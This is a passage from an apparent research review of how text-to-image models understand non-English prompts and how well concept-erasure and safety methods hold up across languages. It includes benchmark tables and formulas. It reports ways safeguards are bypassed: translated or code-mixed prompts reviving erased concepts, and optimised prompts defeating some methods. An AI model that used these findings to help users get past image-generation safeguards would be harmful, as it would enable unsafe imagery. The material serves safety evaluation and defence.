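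When prompts asked for a person of some nationality, about a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures for the Chinese prompts had descriptions that mentioned blood. Some models also drew people with scars and blood for Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts. The bypass rate leaves out this harm because the user did not ask for it. No text filter could prevent it, because the prompt is harmless, but a classifier that checks the finished image could.

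Languages with similar scripts did not always have similar scores. Scores for Italian and Spanish rose and fell together across identities (a correlation of 0.7), as did those for English and German. But scores for Chinese also correlated at 0.7 with those for Korean, which has a different script, and at only 0.3 with those for Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

The results probably extend beyond portraits. When Holtermann and colleagues repeated the test in seven languages with houses instead of people, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.876.

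### Why AltDiffusion was the exception

*AltDiffusion* (2023) describes an image generator designed for several languages from the start. It combines a purpose-trained multilingual text encoder with an existing diffusion model, which was then trained further in two stages. The full system supports eighteen languages. Holtermann and colleagues tested a smaller version and found it weak in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training had not covered. In Hindi it still drew saris in more than 16% of pictures, whatever identity the prompt named. Lack of training does not fully explain the weak results, because Turkish was also outside the training but is not among the weak languages.

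The multilingual encoder cannot be the whole explanation. AltDiffusion and Kandinsky 2.1 both use a version of XLM-R, a language model trained on text in about a hundred languages, yet Kandinsky 2.1's average was almost as low as Stable Diffusion XL's. The further training may have made the difference by teaching AltDiffusion's image model to use the new vectors. But the two systems differ in other ways, and nobody tested them without that step.

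Holtermann and colleagues also looked at where in the encoder the meaning gets lost. An encoder processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output goes to the generator. They instead generated images from the output of every fourth layer. They did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP encoder, and Kandinsky 3, whose encoder is a relative of Google's T5. In both models, scores were only slightly negative in the early layers (except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion 2.1) and became more negative later. In Kandinsky 3, scores for European languages moved back toward neutral from layer 20 onward, while those for most Asian languages became still more negative.

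The paper's explanation is that encoders process meaning mainly in their later layers, and that an encoder with little exposure to a language relies on superficial features there. The Kandinsky 3 result fits this explanation well. The near-neutral early scores are weaker evidence, because pictures from early layers are often close to noise, which resembles both averages about equally.

### Kinds of text encoder

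CLIP encoders learn from captioned pictures, so their vectors carry visual meaning, but only for languages that appear often enough in the captions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL use only CLIP encoders. T5-type encoders learn from text alone and handle long, complicated sentences better. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine T5 with CLIP. The T5 versions common in image generators learned mostly from English text, and both models still showed a strong surface tendency with T5 added.

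A third approach is to align an encoder across languages by training it to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. *PAMUK-BENCH* (Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,200 English prompts with translations into six languages, provides the clearest comparison with ordinary CLIP. In one test, which involves no generator, an encoder must find the right photographs for a written description. Each description scores 1 if the first relevant photograph is ranked first, 0.5 if it is ranked second, and so on, and the average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank.

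| Language of the description | CLIP with its English encoder | CLIP with a multilingual XLM-R encoder |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.471 | 0.552 |
| French | 0.162 | 0.400 |
| Italian | 0.106 | 0.457 |
| Danish | 0.045 | 0.429 |
| Romanian | 0.044 | 0.409 |
| Arabic | 0.004 | 0.342 |
| Hindi | 0.001 | 0.307 |

A score of 0.001 is equivalent to ranking the first relevant photograph 1,000th, so the English encoder effectively could not process Hindi. The multilingual encoder could, though it did worse in Hindi than in any other language. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports that MetaCLIP-2 still does substantially worse in low-resource languages, even though its developers gathered captions from around the world.

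Newer generators often use a large language model as the encoder. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes a small generator that reads prompts through GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI. The generator joins vectors from four of the model's 24 layers. Scale-RAE, one of the generators in PaMuk-Bench, uses Alibaba's Qwen as its encoder.

Microsoft trained Lens on 800 million pictures with only English captions, but it also follows prompts in languages such as Chinese and French. Its text encoder, GPT-OSS, had already learned those languages from text, and the image model could use the encoder's vectors. To choose the encoder, the team trained small generators that differed only in their encoder, using GPT-OSS and three sizes of Qwen3. They concluded that stronger language models generalize better to other languages. The comparison covered English, Chinese, French, Japanese and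 Spanish, so it does not show how Lens would handle a language such as Hausa.

*NeoBabel* (2025) presents a multilingual generator with 2 billion parameters that produced more consistent images across languages than rivals with 7 and 8 billion. Its developers attribute this to the training strategy and the alignment of the data. They also report that the model handles code-mixed prompts well.

### Why English-trained encoders respond to French but not Hindi

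The English CLIP encoder did badly in French, but far better than in Hindi. Millière (2022) gave an early explanation in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. Developers collect captions from the web, and some are in other languages even when nobody intended it, so the model learns to link some foreign words to pictures. Because the tokenizer splits words into pieces, the model also links those pieces to pictures, and related languages share many of them. The English "insects", the French "insectes" and the Italian "insetti" all begin with the same letters, so part of what a model learns from one can carry over to the others. As a result, the generator may respond to a foreign word that is missing from a word filter's English list.

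The Hindi word for an insect has no such overlap, and Devanagari rules out shared pieces altogether. For two of the generators in PaMuk-Bench, Gheorghe and colleagues used an automatic tool to convert the Arabic and Hindi prompts to Latin letters, probably because T5's tokenizer has no pieces for those scripts. Both generators still failed almost completely. Latin letters help only if they spell something that appeared in the encoder's training data. People typing Hindi in Latin letters on a phone spell words differently from the tool and mix in English, so they may well get better results.

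### How well current generators follow prompts in other languages

Gheorghe and colleagues gave four generators the same prompts, mostly captions of everyday photographs, in all seven languages. The table shows the average CLIPScore, which here measures how well each picture matches the English original of its prompt.

| Language | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (CLIP) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (CLIP and T5) | PixArt-Sigma (T5) | Scale-RAE (Qwen) |
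|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.1 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 26.6 |
| French | 22.3 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Italian | 20.3 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 21.2 |
| Danish | 15.9 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 16.5 |
| Romanian | 15.4 | 19.0 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Hindi | 5.8 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 11.4 |
| Arabic | 6.4 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 12.3 |

Scores of 5 or 6 almost certainly mean that most pictures had nothing to do with the prompt, so an unsafe prompt in Hindi would look harmless in a safety test of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whatever the model's safeguards. The scores are not percentages, and a score of 13 does not mean that the pictures match the prompt half as well as a score of 26.

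Qwen, a capable multilingual model, gave Scale-RAE the best scores in Arabic and Hindi. Surprisingly, Stable Diffusion 3.5 did better in the four European languages, even though its encoders are mostly English. As with Kandinsky 2.1, the language model may understand Danish without the image model being able to use its Danish vectors. This result also makes it less likely that Lens's easy transfer to French reflects a general rule.

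Other studies report similar results. *On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduces LingT2I, a benchmark of 33,000 prompts in ten widely used languages, and found unequal performance across them, with trade-offs in which a language's effect depends on the quality being measured. In preliminary tests for *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), the open models HiDream-O1-Image and FLUX.2-dev followed Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably than English and Chinese ones. The researchers then tested those two models only in English and Chinese, and kept the full range of conditions for three commercial systems. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) reports that FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL sometimes produced Japanese-style scenes or unrelated pictures of food for prompts set in Korean contexts.

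Chinese is no longer a hard language for the best generators. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) ranked 18 models separately on Chinese and English prompts and got nearly the same order, with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 first in both. Other models still vary, according to scores the Lens team collected from OneIG, a benchmark with English and Chinese versions. Qwen-Image scored 0.539 in English and 0.548 in Chinese, while Lens fell from 0.557 to 0.525, FLUX.2-Klein from 0.532 to 0.430 and HiDream-I1 from 0.477 to 0.337. These scores also reward style, variety and correct lettering in the picture, so they measure comprehension only loosely. By default, GPT-5.5 rewrites each prompt before Lens receives it, which may account for part of Lens's Chinese score.

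A fair comparison between languages needs prompts that ask for the same things. *WeGenBench* (2026) samples its Chinese and English prompts separately to reflect what users of each language tend to ask for, and its Chinese prompts lean toward long, detailed descriptions. A difference between its Chinese and English results could therefore come from the requests as much as from the language. PaMuk-Bench avoids this problem by using translations, about four-fifths of which people corrected or wrote.

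Good comprehension doesn't make pictures identical across languages, either. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, showed that gender bias changes with the language of the prompt. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) found the opposite problem to Holtermann and colleagues: given a plain noun in another language, multilingual models often drew culturally neutral or slightly English-looking pictures. The two results are compatible because the prompts in *SoS* named an identity that usually clashed with the language, whereas a bare noun leaves the culture open. A model whose languages share one set of vectors may then fill the gap with what it learned from English captions. This is bad for a user in Seoul who wants a Korean house, but it could help safety, because a request that ends up close to its English version is also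 closer to the English safeguards.

### What better encoders would do to safety

A generator's comprehension of a language can improve quickly with little training. Gheorghe and colleagues tuned their generators on several thousand translated prompts per language. For PixArt-Sigma they adjusted only the text encoder, training it so that a translated prompt produced the same output from the image model as the English original. The Hindi score rose from 6.2 to 23.2, not far below the English score of 26.3. The image model could already draw these scenes, but the text encoder had not been able to convey the Hindi prompts to it. The same tuning could also make Hindi prompts work for harmful scenes that a generator can already draw but nobody has yet managed to request in Hindi.

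The effect of a better text encoder on the bypass rate depends on the safeguards. For example, an invented generator has no text filter, and its safety tuning suppresses the harm in 70% of the English prompts it interprets correctly but in none of the Hindi ones. It interprets 10% of Hindi prompts correctly, so its bypass rate in Hindi is 10%. A new encoder raises the share it interprets correctly to 90%. If the safety tuning still has no effect in Hindi, the bypass rate rises to 90%. If the tuning now works as well as in English, the rate is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. The rate nearly triples even in this case, because only poor comprehension had kept it at 10%.

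The better case requires a safeguard that acts on something the languages share. Safety tuning does this only if the new encoder places Hindi requests within the region of vectors that the tuning covers. Placing them close enough for the generator to draw the subject isn't sufficient. A separate text filter doesn't benefit from the new encoder because it processes the prompt separately. Cleaning the training pictures doesn't depend on the encoder. Microsoft did this for Lens, using a classifier to remove sexual and other unsuitable images.

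The order in which a developer erases a concept and tunes the encoder may also matter. The PaMuk-Bench method trains the encoder so that the model responds to a translated prompt as it does to the English one. If the developer erased the concept first, the Hindi prompt should also produce the erased result, provided that the training prompts included the concept. Captions of everyday photographs mostly would not include it, so a developer who trained on them could end up with a generator that handles Hindi well but matches the safe English behaviour only for harmless subjects.

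## Concepts removed in English and requested in five other languages

Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws a recognisable Pikachu for most English, Spanish, French and German prompts that name the character. A developer who wants to remove Pikachu usually gives the erasure method only the English name. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the removal also holds in other languages. They applied seven methods to 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of harmful content (nudity, violence and disturbing scenes).

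*A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sorts most erasure methods into two families. Output-based methods, such as ESD, train the image model to make different predictions when a prompt names the concept. Attention-based methods, such as UCE, change the layers that carry the prompt's meaning into the picture.

### How ESD changes the model's predictions

At each step of generation, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture. It makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the difference between them points towards whatever the prompt describes. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the model so that its prediction for the concept's name points the opposite way. It minimises

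**L = E ‖ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) − [ε_θ\*(xₜ, t) − η(ε_θ\*(xₜ, c, t) − ε_θ\*(xₜ, t))]‖²**

Here xₜ is the unfinished picture at step t, and c is the concept's name in English. ε_θ is the prediction of the model in training and ε_θ\* that of the original model, which stays fixed. Terms without c are predictions made without a prompt, and η sets the strength of the push. (Moon and colleagues print the first term without c, apparently by mistake.)

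Suppose a prediction were a single number, and the original model predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "Pikachu", so the concept adds 0.3. With η = 1, ESD trains the model to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for "Pikachu", which moves the picture away from the character.

The formula contains only the English name, so the change affects a French prompt only if that prompt uses the same altered weights. Which weights are altered depends on the variant of ESD. According to the supplement to the conference version, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025), the team changed only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt is fed into the image model, for celebrities, styles and characters. For harmful content, they changed the model's other layers instead. Those layers don't process the prompt directly, so the second variant should depend less on the prompt's language.

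### How UCE edits the cross-attention matrices

Cross-attention layers multiply the text encoder's vectors by matrices before the image model uses them. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) replaces each matrix W_old with a new one, W, that solves a least-squares problem:

**min over W: Σ_{i∈E} ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ\*‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²**

E is the set of concepts to erase and P the set to preserve. The target vᵢ\* is what the old matrix produced for a harmless replacement, such as an empty prompt. The first sum therefore makes the erased name behave like the replacement, and the second keeps other concepts as they were. The problem has an exact solution, which took about six seconds to compute in Moon and colleagues' tests, compared with 106 minutes for ESD.

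An idealised case shows what happens to a translation. Suppose a developer erases one concept, with vector c, and preserves nothing. Many matrices would turn c into v\*, so take the one that differs least from the old matrix:

**W = W_old + (v\* − W_old c)cᵀ / ‖c‖²**

Now let d be the vector of a translated word, with the same length as c. Multiplying it by the new matrix gives

**Wd = W_old d + cos(c, d) × (v\* − W_old c)**

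The expression in brackets is the full edit applied to the English word. A translation with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the English word receives 90% of that edit, and one at 0.2 receives 20%.

These percentages are not the chance of blocking a picture. Even at a similarity of 0.9, the edit doesn't change the part of d at right angles to c, which has √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of d's length. That part may or may not be enough to evoke the concept. Pham and colleagues found that a model usually still draws a concept after they add noise to the prompt's vectors, so an inexact vector can still produce the concept.

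When the developer also protects other concepts from the edit, a translation can be fairly close to the erased English word and still be unaffected, if the two resemble each other only in ways the developer chose to protect. Suppose the English word is represented by the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and its translation by (0.8, 0, 0.6), which gives a similarity of 0.64. If the developer fully protects everything along the first coordinate, the edit has to work through the second, where the translation has a zero, so the edit doesn't change the translated word.

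### The multilingual test

Moon and colleagues had a language model write about 10,000 English prompts per concept, most describing a whole scene. They picked 1,000 at random for each concept and had a language model translate them into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. They measured how many of the resulting pictures showed the concept.

The counts came from automatic detectors: a face recogniser for the celebrities, the Q16 classifier for harmful content, and a vision-language model for styles and characters. The vision-language model compared each picture with three from the unmodified generator. In a separate check, it found about 83% of the pictures that contained a given style or character. It wrongly flagged 4.7% of pictures without the given style and 1.5% of those without the given character.

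The other five methods work as follows:

- SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) steers each picture away from a list of unwanted terms during generation, without changing the weights.
- AC (Ablating Concepts) trains the model to treat a name like a broader term. "Taylor Swift", for instance, becomes "middle aged woman".
- SA (Selective Amnesia) retrains the model towards a substitute while protecting the weights that matter most for other subjects.
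- Receler trains a small added module with ESD's objective.
- MACE fine-tunes a small set of extra weights, using masks that mark where the concept appears in training pictures.

The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the concept, first for English prompts and then on average for the five translations.

| Model | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
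| Unmodified | 62.8 → 68.6 | 63.8 → 43.8 | 68.3 → 51.0 | 64.7 → 37.7 |
| SLD | 1.2 → 1.0 | 21.3 → 10.3 | 34.9 → 21.7 | 33.9 → 8.0 |
| AC | 2.2 → 12.8 | 41.3 → 23.5 | 33.0 → 25.3 | 43.8 → 22.2 |
| ESD | 8.5 → 7.1 | 9.8 → 3.1 | 4.7 → 1.6 | 34.3 → 19.1 |
| UCE | <1 → <1 | 36.3 → 20.1 | 3.4 → 1.4 | 60.3 → 30.9 |
| SA | <1 → <1 | 19.9 → 10.3 | 16.3 → 9.0 | 32.8 → 15.8 |
| Receler | <1 → <1 | 3.8 → 1.2 | 2.6 → 0.8 | 27.2 → 11.7 |
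| MACE | <1 → <1 | 19.6 → 7.5 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 35.4 |

The figures for harmful content are averages over the three concepts in the paper's appendix. For most models, the paper's summary table lists lower rates for translated prompts. The SLD figure for characters in translated prompts excludes Italian because the published Italian row for characters duplicates the row for styles. The corresponding MACE figure comes from the corrected tables in the 2025 supplement.

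### Which methods transfer

Most rates are lower for the translated prompts, including those of the unmodified model, which has no safeguard. It produced harmful content for 64.7% of the English prompts and 37.7% of the translated ones, presumably because it processed fewer of those correctly. The surviving share is a fairer measure. It is a method's rate divided by the unmodified model's rate in the same language. For ESD and harmful content, the share is 34.3 / 64.7 = 53% in English and 19.1 / 37.7 = 51% in translation.

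The surviving share corresponds to 1 − s in the identity for the bypass rate, because no text filter was involved and comprehension cancels out as long as the erasure has not also damaged the model's ability to follow prompts. This table gives the surviving share in per cent, first for English and then for the translations.

| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
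| SLD | 2 → 1 | 33 → 24 | 51 → 41 | 52 → 21 |
| AC | 4 → 19 | 65 → 54 | 48 → 50 | 68 → 59 |
| ESD | 14 → 10 | 15 → 7 | 7 → 3 | 53 → 51 |
| UCE | <1 → <1 | 57 → 46 | 5 → 3 | 93 → 82 |
| SA | <1 → <1 | 31 → 24 | 24 → 18 | 51 → 42 |
| Receler | 1 → 1 | 6 → 3 | 4 → 2 | 42 → 31 |
| MACE | <1 → <1 | 31 → 17 | 7 → 6 | 53 → 94 |

Erasure was about as effective in the five languages as in English, or more so, with two clear exceptions. Receler and ESD were the strongest of the methods that change weights, as Moon and colleagues also conclude. However, the share of violent content that survived ESD rose from 51% to 60%, which ESD's average for harmful content does not show.

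UCE's effect also carried over to the other languages, but for harmful content it was already very small in English. Moon and colleagues rank UCE fifth of seven methods for multilingual robustness, using raw rates, which combine how well a method works in English with how much of its effect is lost in translation. UCE also appeared weak in their test with automatically optimised prompts, where the model with UCE produced harmful content for 78.0% of prompts and the unmodified model for 79.6%.

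MACE failed most clearly, removing almost half of the harmful content in English but almost none in translation. For nudity, its translated rate was 31.0%, slightly above the unmodified model's 30.1%. Moon and colleagues had used lists of words to train it to remove harmful content, so the erasure may have stayed tied to those words. The edit also made pictures match ordinary captions much less closely. On a standard measure of this, MACE's model scored −1.403, compared with 0.172 for the unmodified model. Some of the pictures that Q16 flagged may have been distorted rather than harmful, but the published rates don't show how many.

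SLD did surprisingly well at suppressing harmful content when prompts were translated. Its list of unwanted terms stays the same whatever language the user writes in, while a prompt the model interprets poorly probably steers it less strongly towards harmful content, making that content easier to suppress. However, SLD does not remove this content from the model. A second kind of optimised prompt produced harmful content in 57.7% of pictures with SLD, against 57.3% with the unmodified model.

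### Names that stay the same in translation

The celebrity results are weaker evidence about translation than they seem, because a name like "Taylor Swift" is spelled the same in all five languages. An erasure method that catches the name in English receives the same letters in a French prompt. The unmodified model drew celebrities more often from translated prompts than from English ones, reaching 73.1% in German. Perhaps it picked up less of the scene description, so the celebrity it recognised filled more of the image.

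After AC erased Taylor Swift, she appeared in 2.1% of pictures for English prompts and 44.4% for translated ones. For Tom Cruise, the rates were 0.5% and 37.5%. The failure was similar in all five languages, and these two people account for nearly two-thirds of AC's translated average. For the other eight celebrities, the rate rose from about 2.5% with English prompts to 5.7% with translated ones.

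The surrounding words probably explain this, since a change in the name can't. A text encoder's vector for a name depends on the rest of the sentence, and AC had been trained to suppress these names in English sentences. It is unclear why the effect was so large for two people and small for the others.

Characters partly test what happens when a name does change between languages. Italians call Mickey Mouse "Topolino", and the unmodified model drew him for only 34.2% of the Italian prompts, compared with 62.7% to 77.8% in the other four languages. After UCE erased "Mickey Mouse", the Italian rate fell to 0.3%. The edit may also have worked on "Topolino", or the translations may have kept the English name in some prompts, which could account for most of the 34.2%. Moon and colleagues do not report which name the translations used.

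Of the four categories, harmful content is the best test, because people describe it with ordinary words that differ between languages. Erasure was also weakest in this category. Even Receler, the best of the weight-changing methods, left 42% of the harmful content in English and 31% in translation. Moon and colleagues suggest that harmful content is difficult to erase because it is associated with such a wide range of words.

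### Broad erasure and its cost

An edit wide enough to cover a French word is likely to cover related English words too. Moon and colleagues measured this side effect by finding 100 dictionary words close to each erased concept and prompting the models for a picture of each. The unmodified model drew what the word named in 59.2% of cases. Models edited with UCE and AC did so in 53.5% and 52.8% of cases, but those edited with Receler and ESD, the two methods that held up best across languages, did so in only 31.6% and 26.0%.

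Erasing Pikachu with ESD also cut the share of banana prompts that produced a banana from 80% to 20%, and Receler cut it to 10%, presumably because bananas are yellow too. Each of these percentages comes from only ten pictures. With UCE the share fell only to 60%, but erasing Mickey Mouse with UCE also removed Minnie Mouse completely, as the cosine calculation would predict for two names that share a word and a subject.

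SA's low rates are due even more to damage to its models, which drew only 13.1% of the neighbouring words correctly after more than 476 hours of computation per concept. In a safety test, a picture spoiled by the erasure looks the same as one the model got wrong because it didn't understand the prompt. Broad damage doesn't guarantee that the erasure will carry over to other languages. MACE's model for harmful content drew only 13.3% of the neighbouring words correctly and still failed on translated prompts.

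Moon and colleagues did not repeat this check in the other languages. They also tested only in English whether an edited model still draws the rest of a scene, such as the sunglasses and the lake in a prompt about Sonic. ESD could therefore have a low rate on translated prompts partly because the edited model no longer understands some French prompts that the unmodified model did.

### Languages and models outside the test

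The five languages are a favourable sample because all are European, use the Latin alphabet and share many word pieces with English. They are also plentiful on the web, and none is low-resource. As expected from such similar languages, the results varied little. The unmodified model's rate for styles ranged from 40.8% to 47.2% across the five.

The results can't simply be extended to Hindi. Stable Diffusion 1.5 barely processes Hindi, so the rates before and after erasure would both consist largely of detector errors, and the surviving share would mean little. The difficult case is a generator that understands Hindi well but places Hindi words some distance from their English equivalents. The cosine calculation predicts a weak edit for such a generator, which could then still produce the erased concept when prompted in Hindi.

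The test also covers only one generator, first released in 2022. Newer systems that use T5 or a large language model as the encoder arrange their vectors differently, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to them. The benchmark did not include code-mixed prompts. In *MacPrompt*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that mixtures of languages could bring back concepts that erasure had supposedly removed.

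### Varied prompts, safety-tuned encoders and preference tuning

AC's trouble with Taylor Swift fits the criticism that erasure methods reduce a concept to a single text embedding. Pham and colleagues share this view, and their remedy for output-based methods, called Diversified Prompting, trains on the name in many contexts. In place of "Henry Cavill" alone, the model learns from prompts such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving", each paired with the same scene featuring an ordinary man:

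**L₁ = ‖ε_θ′(τ(k + c_e)) − ε_θ(τ(k + c_a))‖²**

Here k is the context, c_e is the concept to erase, c_a is its harmless replacement, and τ is the text encoder. ε_θ′ is the prediction of the model being trained, and ε_θ is the prediction of the original model.

Attention-based methods need a different version, because erasing whole prompts also erases their other content, such as waving. For these methods, Pham and colleagues blend the vectors of the name's word pieces with vectors from the contexts and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. They report better erasure with less damage to other concepts, and an automated score in their celebrity test improved by roughly half.

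The contexts in their examples are English. Adding French or Hindi contexts would be a direct way to address the failure that Moon and colleagues found, if the encoder understands them. For harmful content, developers would need to translate both the concept and its context.

A safety-tuned encoder puts the safeguard one step earlier. *SafeR-CLIP*, by Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), retrains CLIP so that an unsafe caption produces a vector close to that of a safe picture. For each unsafe caption, the original encoder first finds the most similar safe caption in the training data. The text encoder then learns to reduce

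**L = log(1 + exp(cos(t\*, v\*) − cos(t\*, v̂)))**

where t\* is its vector for the unsafe caption, v\* is the original encoder's vector for the matching unsafe picture, and v̂ is the vector for the picture that goes with the safe caption. The loss falls as the caption moves away from the unsafe picture and towards the safe one.

Pairing each unsafe caption with a similar safe one limits the loss of accuracy. An earlier method, Safe-CLIP, used fixed pairs and matched a caption about a gun near a child with one about a cake. Safe-CLIP reduced CLIP's accuracy at classifying pictures without task-specific training by 22%, and Yousaf and colleagues recovered up to 8%.

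Such an encoder's ability to protect users in other languages would depend on which captions it learns from. Because the target is a picture, a developer could pair the same safe picture with translations of the unsafe caption. The step that searches for a similar safe caption would still have to run in English, since the original CLIP encoder can't match Hindi captions reliably.

Moon and colleagues' comparison has no surviving share for safety-tuned encoders or preference-tuned generators because it includes neither. The effect of preference tuning is harder to predict than that of UCE, because preference tuning adjusts many weights at once and has no simple formula linking a prompt's vector to the size of the change. Measuring it would require translating the unsafe prompts, running them through the generator before and after tuning, and comparing the two rates within each language, as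 in the benchmark. Adding harmless prompts in each language would show whether a fall in the rate came from the learned preference or from damage to the model's comprehension.

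## Unsafe prompts in Chinese put to seven image models

Chinese shares almost no word pieces with English, so it is a harder test than the European languages in the erasure benchmark. Leng and colleagues, who had found that an automated judge labels garbled pictures safe, gave seven open models the same unsafe prompts in English and Chinese. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster version, Large Turbo, are diffusion models from Stability AI. The other five are multimodal language models: Bagel from ByteDance, Janus and Janus Pro from DeepSeek, TokenFlow, and VILA-U.

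### Prompts and scoring

The full study used 1,184 English prompts and ten pictures per prompt from each model, 82,880 pictures in all. The Chinese test used only one set of 30 prompts, covering sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. Leng and colleagues had expanded these from short, tag-like prompts into long, complex sentences to test how well the models understood language. They translated the sentences with Google Translate and bilingual experts corrected the results, so mistranslation is unlikely to have affected the results much.

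A prompt's unsafe score is the share of its ten pictures that OpenAI's moderation tool flags, so a model's average over the 30 prompts is the flagged share of 300 pictures. In a check on 400 pictures, the tool matched human labels 89.2% of the time, compared with 73.5% and 59.0% for two alternative classifiers. The score is close to a bypass rate, but it also counts unsafe pictures that don't show what the prompt asked for.

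Leng and colleagues switched off all external safeguards. TokenFlow and VILA-U also couldn't refuse in words, because they can't produce text while generating images. Without a filter, the identity for the bypass rate reduces to roughly c × (1 − s), so a low score means either that the model did not understand the prompts or that its weights suppressed the harmful content.

### Scores in English and Chinese

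| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion | 0.280 | 0.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Diffusion | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| Bagel | Multimodal | 0.327 to 0.613 | at most 0.197 |
| Janus | Multimodal | 0.373 to 0.613 | 0.183 |
| Janus Pro | Multimodal | 0.613 | 0.197 |
| TokenFlow | Multimodal | 0.300 | at most 0.197 |
| VILA-U | Multimodal | 0.460 to 0.613 | 0.243 |

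The paper plots the English results for Bagel, Janus and VILA-U without stating their averages, so the table gives ranges for them. Each range runs from the model's score after an image filter removed some of its pictures to Janus Pro's score, the highest of the five. The limits for Bagel and TokenFlow in Chinese follow from the statement that VILA-U and Janus Pro produced the most unsafe pictures.

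Every model scored lower in Chinese than in English. Janus Pro's score fell by 68%, and each of the other multimodal models scored at least a third lower, even on the most cautious reading of the ranges. The three multimodal models with exact Chinese scores each still produced an unsafe picture roughly one time in five. The moderation tool flagged none of the 600 pictures the diffusion models made from Chinese prompts.

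With so few prompts, the order of the multimodal models in Chinese is uncertain. Janus's scores for individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.180, which gives its average a standard error of about 0.03. A different set of 30 prompts could easily put Janus ahead of Janus Pro. The drop from 0.613 to 0.197 is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

The average also understates how often a persistent user could get an unsafe picture. Janus's median score in Chinese was 0.15, so at least half of the Chinese prompts produced at least one unsafe picture in ten attempts, while at least a quarter produced none.

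### Damaged images as a sign of comprehension failure

Leng and colleagues attribute the diffusion models' zeros to language. They report that both models produced damaged or unrelated pictures for the Chinese prompts. By "damaged" they mean garbled shapes, black patches, or written words instead of a scene.

A safeguard could also cause such damage, for instance if safety tuning had taught a model to produce noise in response to unsafe words. To test this, they took 50 English prompts derived from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the unsafe words. If a safeguard were responsible, the harmless versions should have produced far fewer damaged pictures. The table shows the share of damaged pictures.

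| Model | Harmless versions | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 75.5% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Janus | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Bagel | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| TokenFlow | 4.5% | 0% |
| Janus Pro and VILA-U (each) | 0% | 0% |

The diffusion models did almost as badly on the harmless prompts, so unsafe words were not the main cause. The 4.5-point difference for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large could be due to chance. Ten pictures for each of 50 prompts would make 500 per cell, but several percentages, such as 75.5%, are impossible with 500 pictures. They fit a sample of 200, which would make the rates less precise.

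This check was entirely in English. It shows that these two models can fail on a sentence for reasons unrelated to safety, and that such failures lower their unsafe scores. Explaining the zero scores in Chinese the same way is an inference from the description of the Chinese pictures, not from a count. The inference is still reliable, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 also produced mostly unrelated pictures for harmless prompts in Hindi and Arabic. Testing thirty harmless prompts in Chinese would have settled the question directly.

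The English damage rates are surprisingly high for a model that handles captions of everyday photographs well. Slang and sentence structure evidently matter as well as language. In one example, the prompt was a vulgar complaint that a place was filthy. The diffusion models drew some of its words, while Janus and VILA-U drew a squalid, run-down place.

Correcting for damage changes the comparison between the two kinds of model. On the full set of 500 prompts from 4chan, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had an unsafe score of only 0.027 after an image filter. If 80% of its pictures were damaged and therefore harmless, the score among the remaining 20% was 0.027 / 0.20, or 0.135. The same calculation gives between 0.100 and 0.154 for four of the multimodal models and 0.369 for VILA-U. Large Turbo's score rises only to 0.041, so poor comprehension does not fully explain why it is low. These figures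 are rough because the damage rates come from 50 prompts that Leng and colleagues chose partly for their complicated structure, and the rate for all 500 may be lower.

This correction doesn't work for the Chinese scores of zero. If a model understood none of the prompts, the calculation is zero divided by zero, and the result is not evidence about its safety tuning. The English scores are more informative. Given English sentences, the same models produced unsafe pictures 28% and 20% of the time. If they understood Chinese better, their Chinese scores would probably move towards those figures.

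Leng and colleagues also tested a rival explanation for the multimodal models' higher scores, that their language component makes an unsafe prompt more extreme before the model draws it. They asked Bagel, Janus and Janus Pro to rephrase the 30 English prompts and measured the toxicity of the rephrased prompts with an automatic tool. Average toxicity fell from 0.368 to 0.247, 0.210 and 0.117 respectively. This result doesn't support the explanation, though a model may treat a sentence differently when asked to rephrase it than when asked to draw it.

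### How sensitive the English comparison is to the classifier

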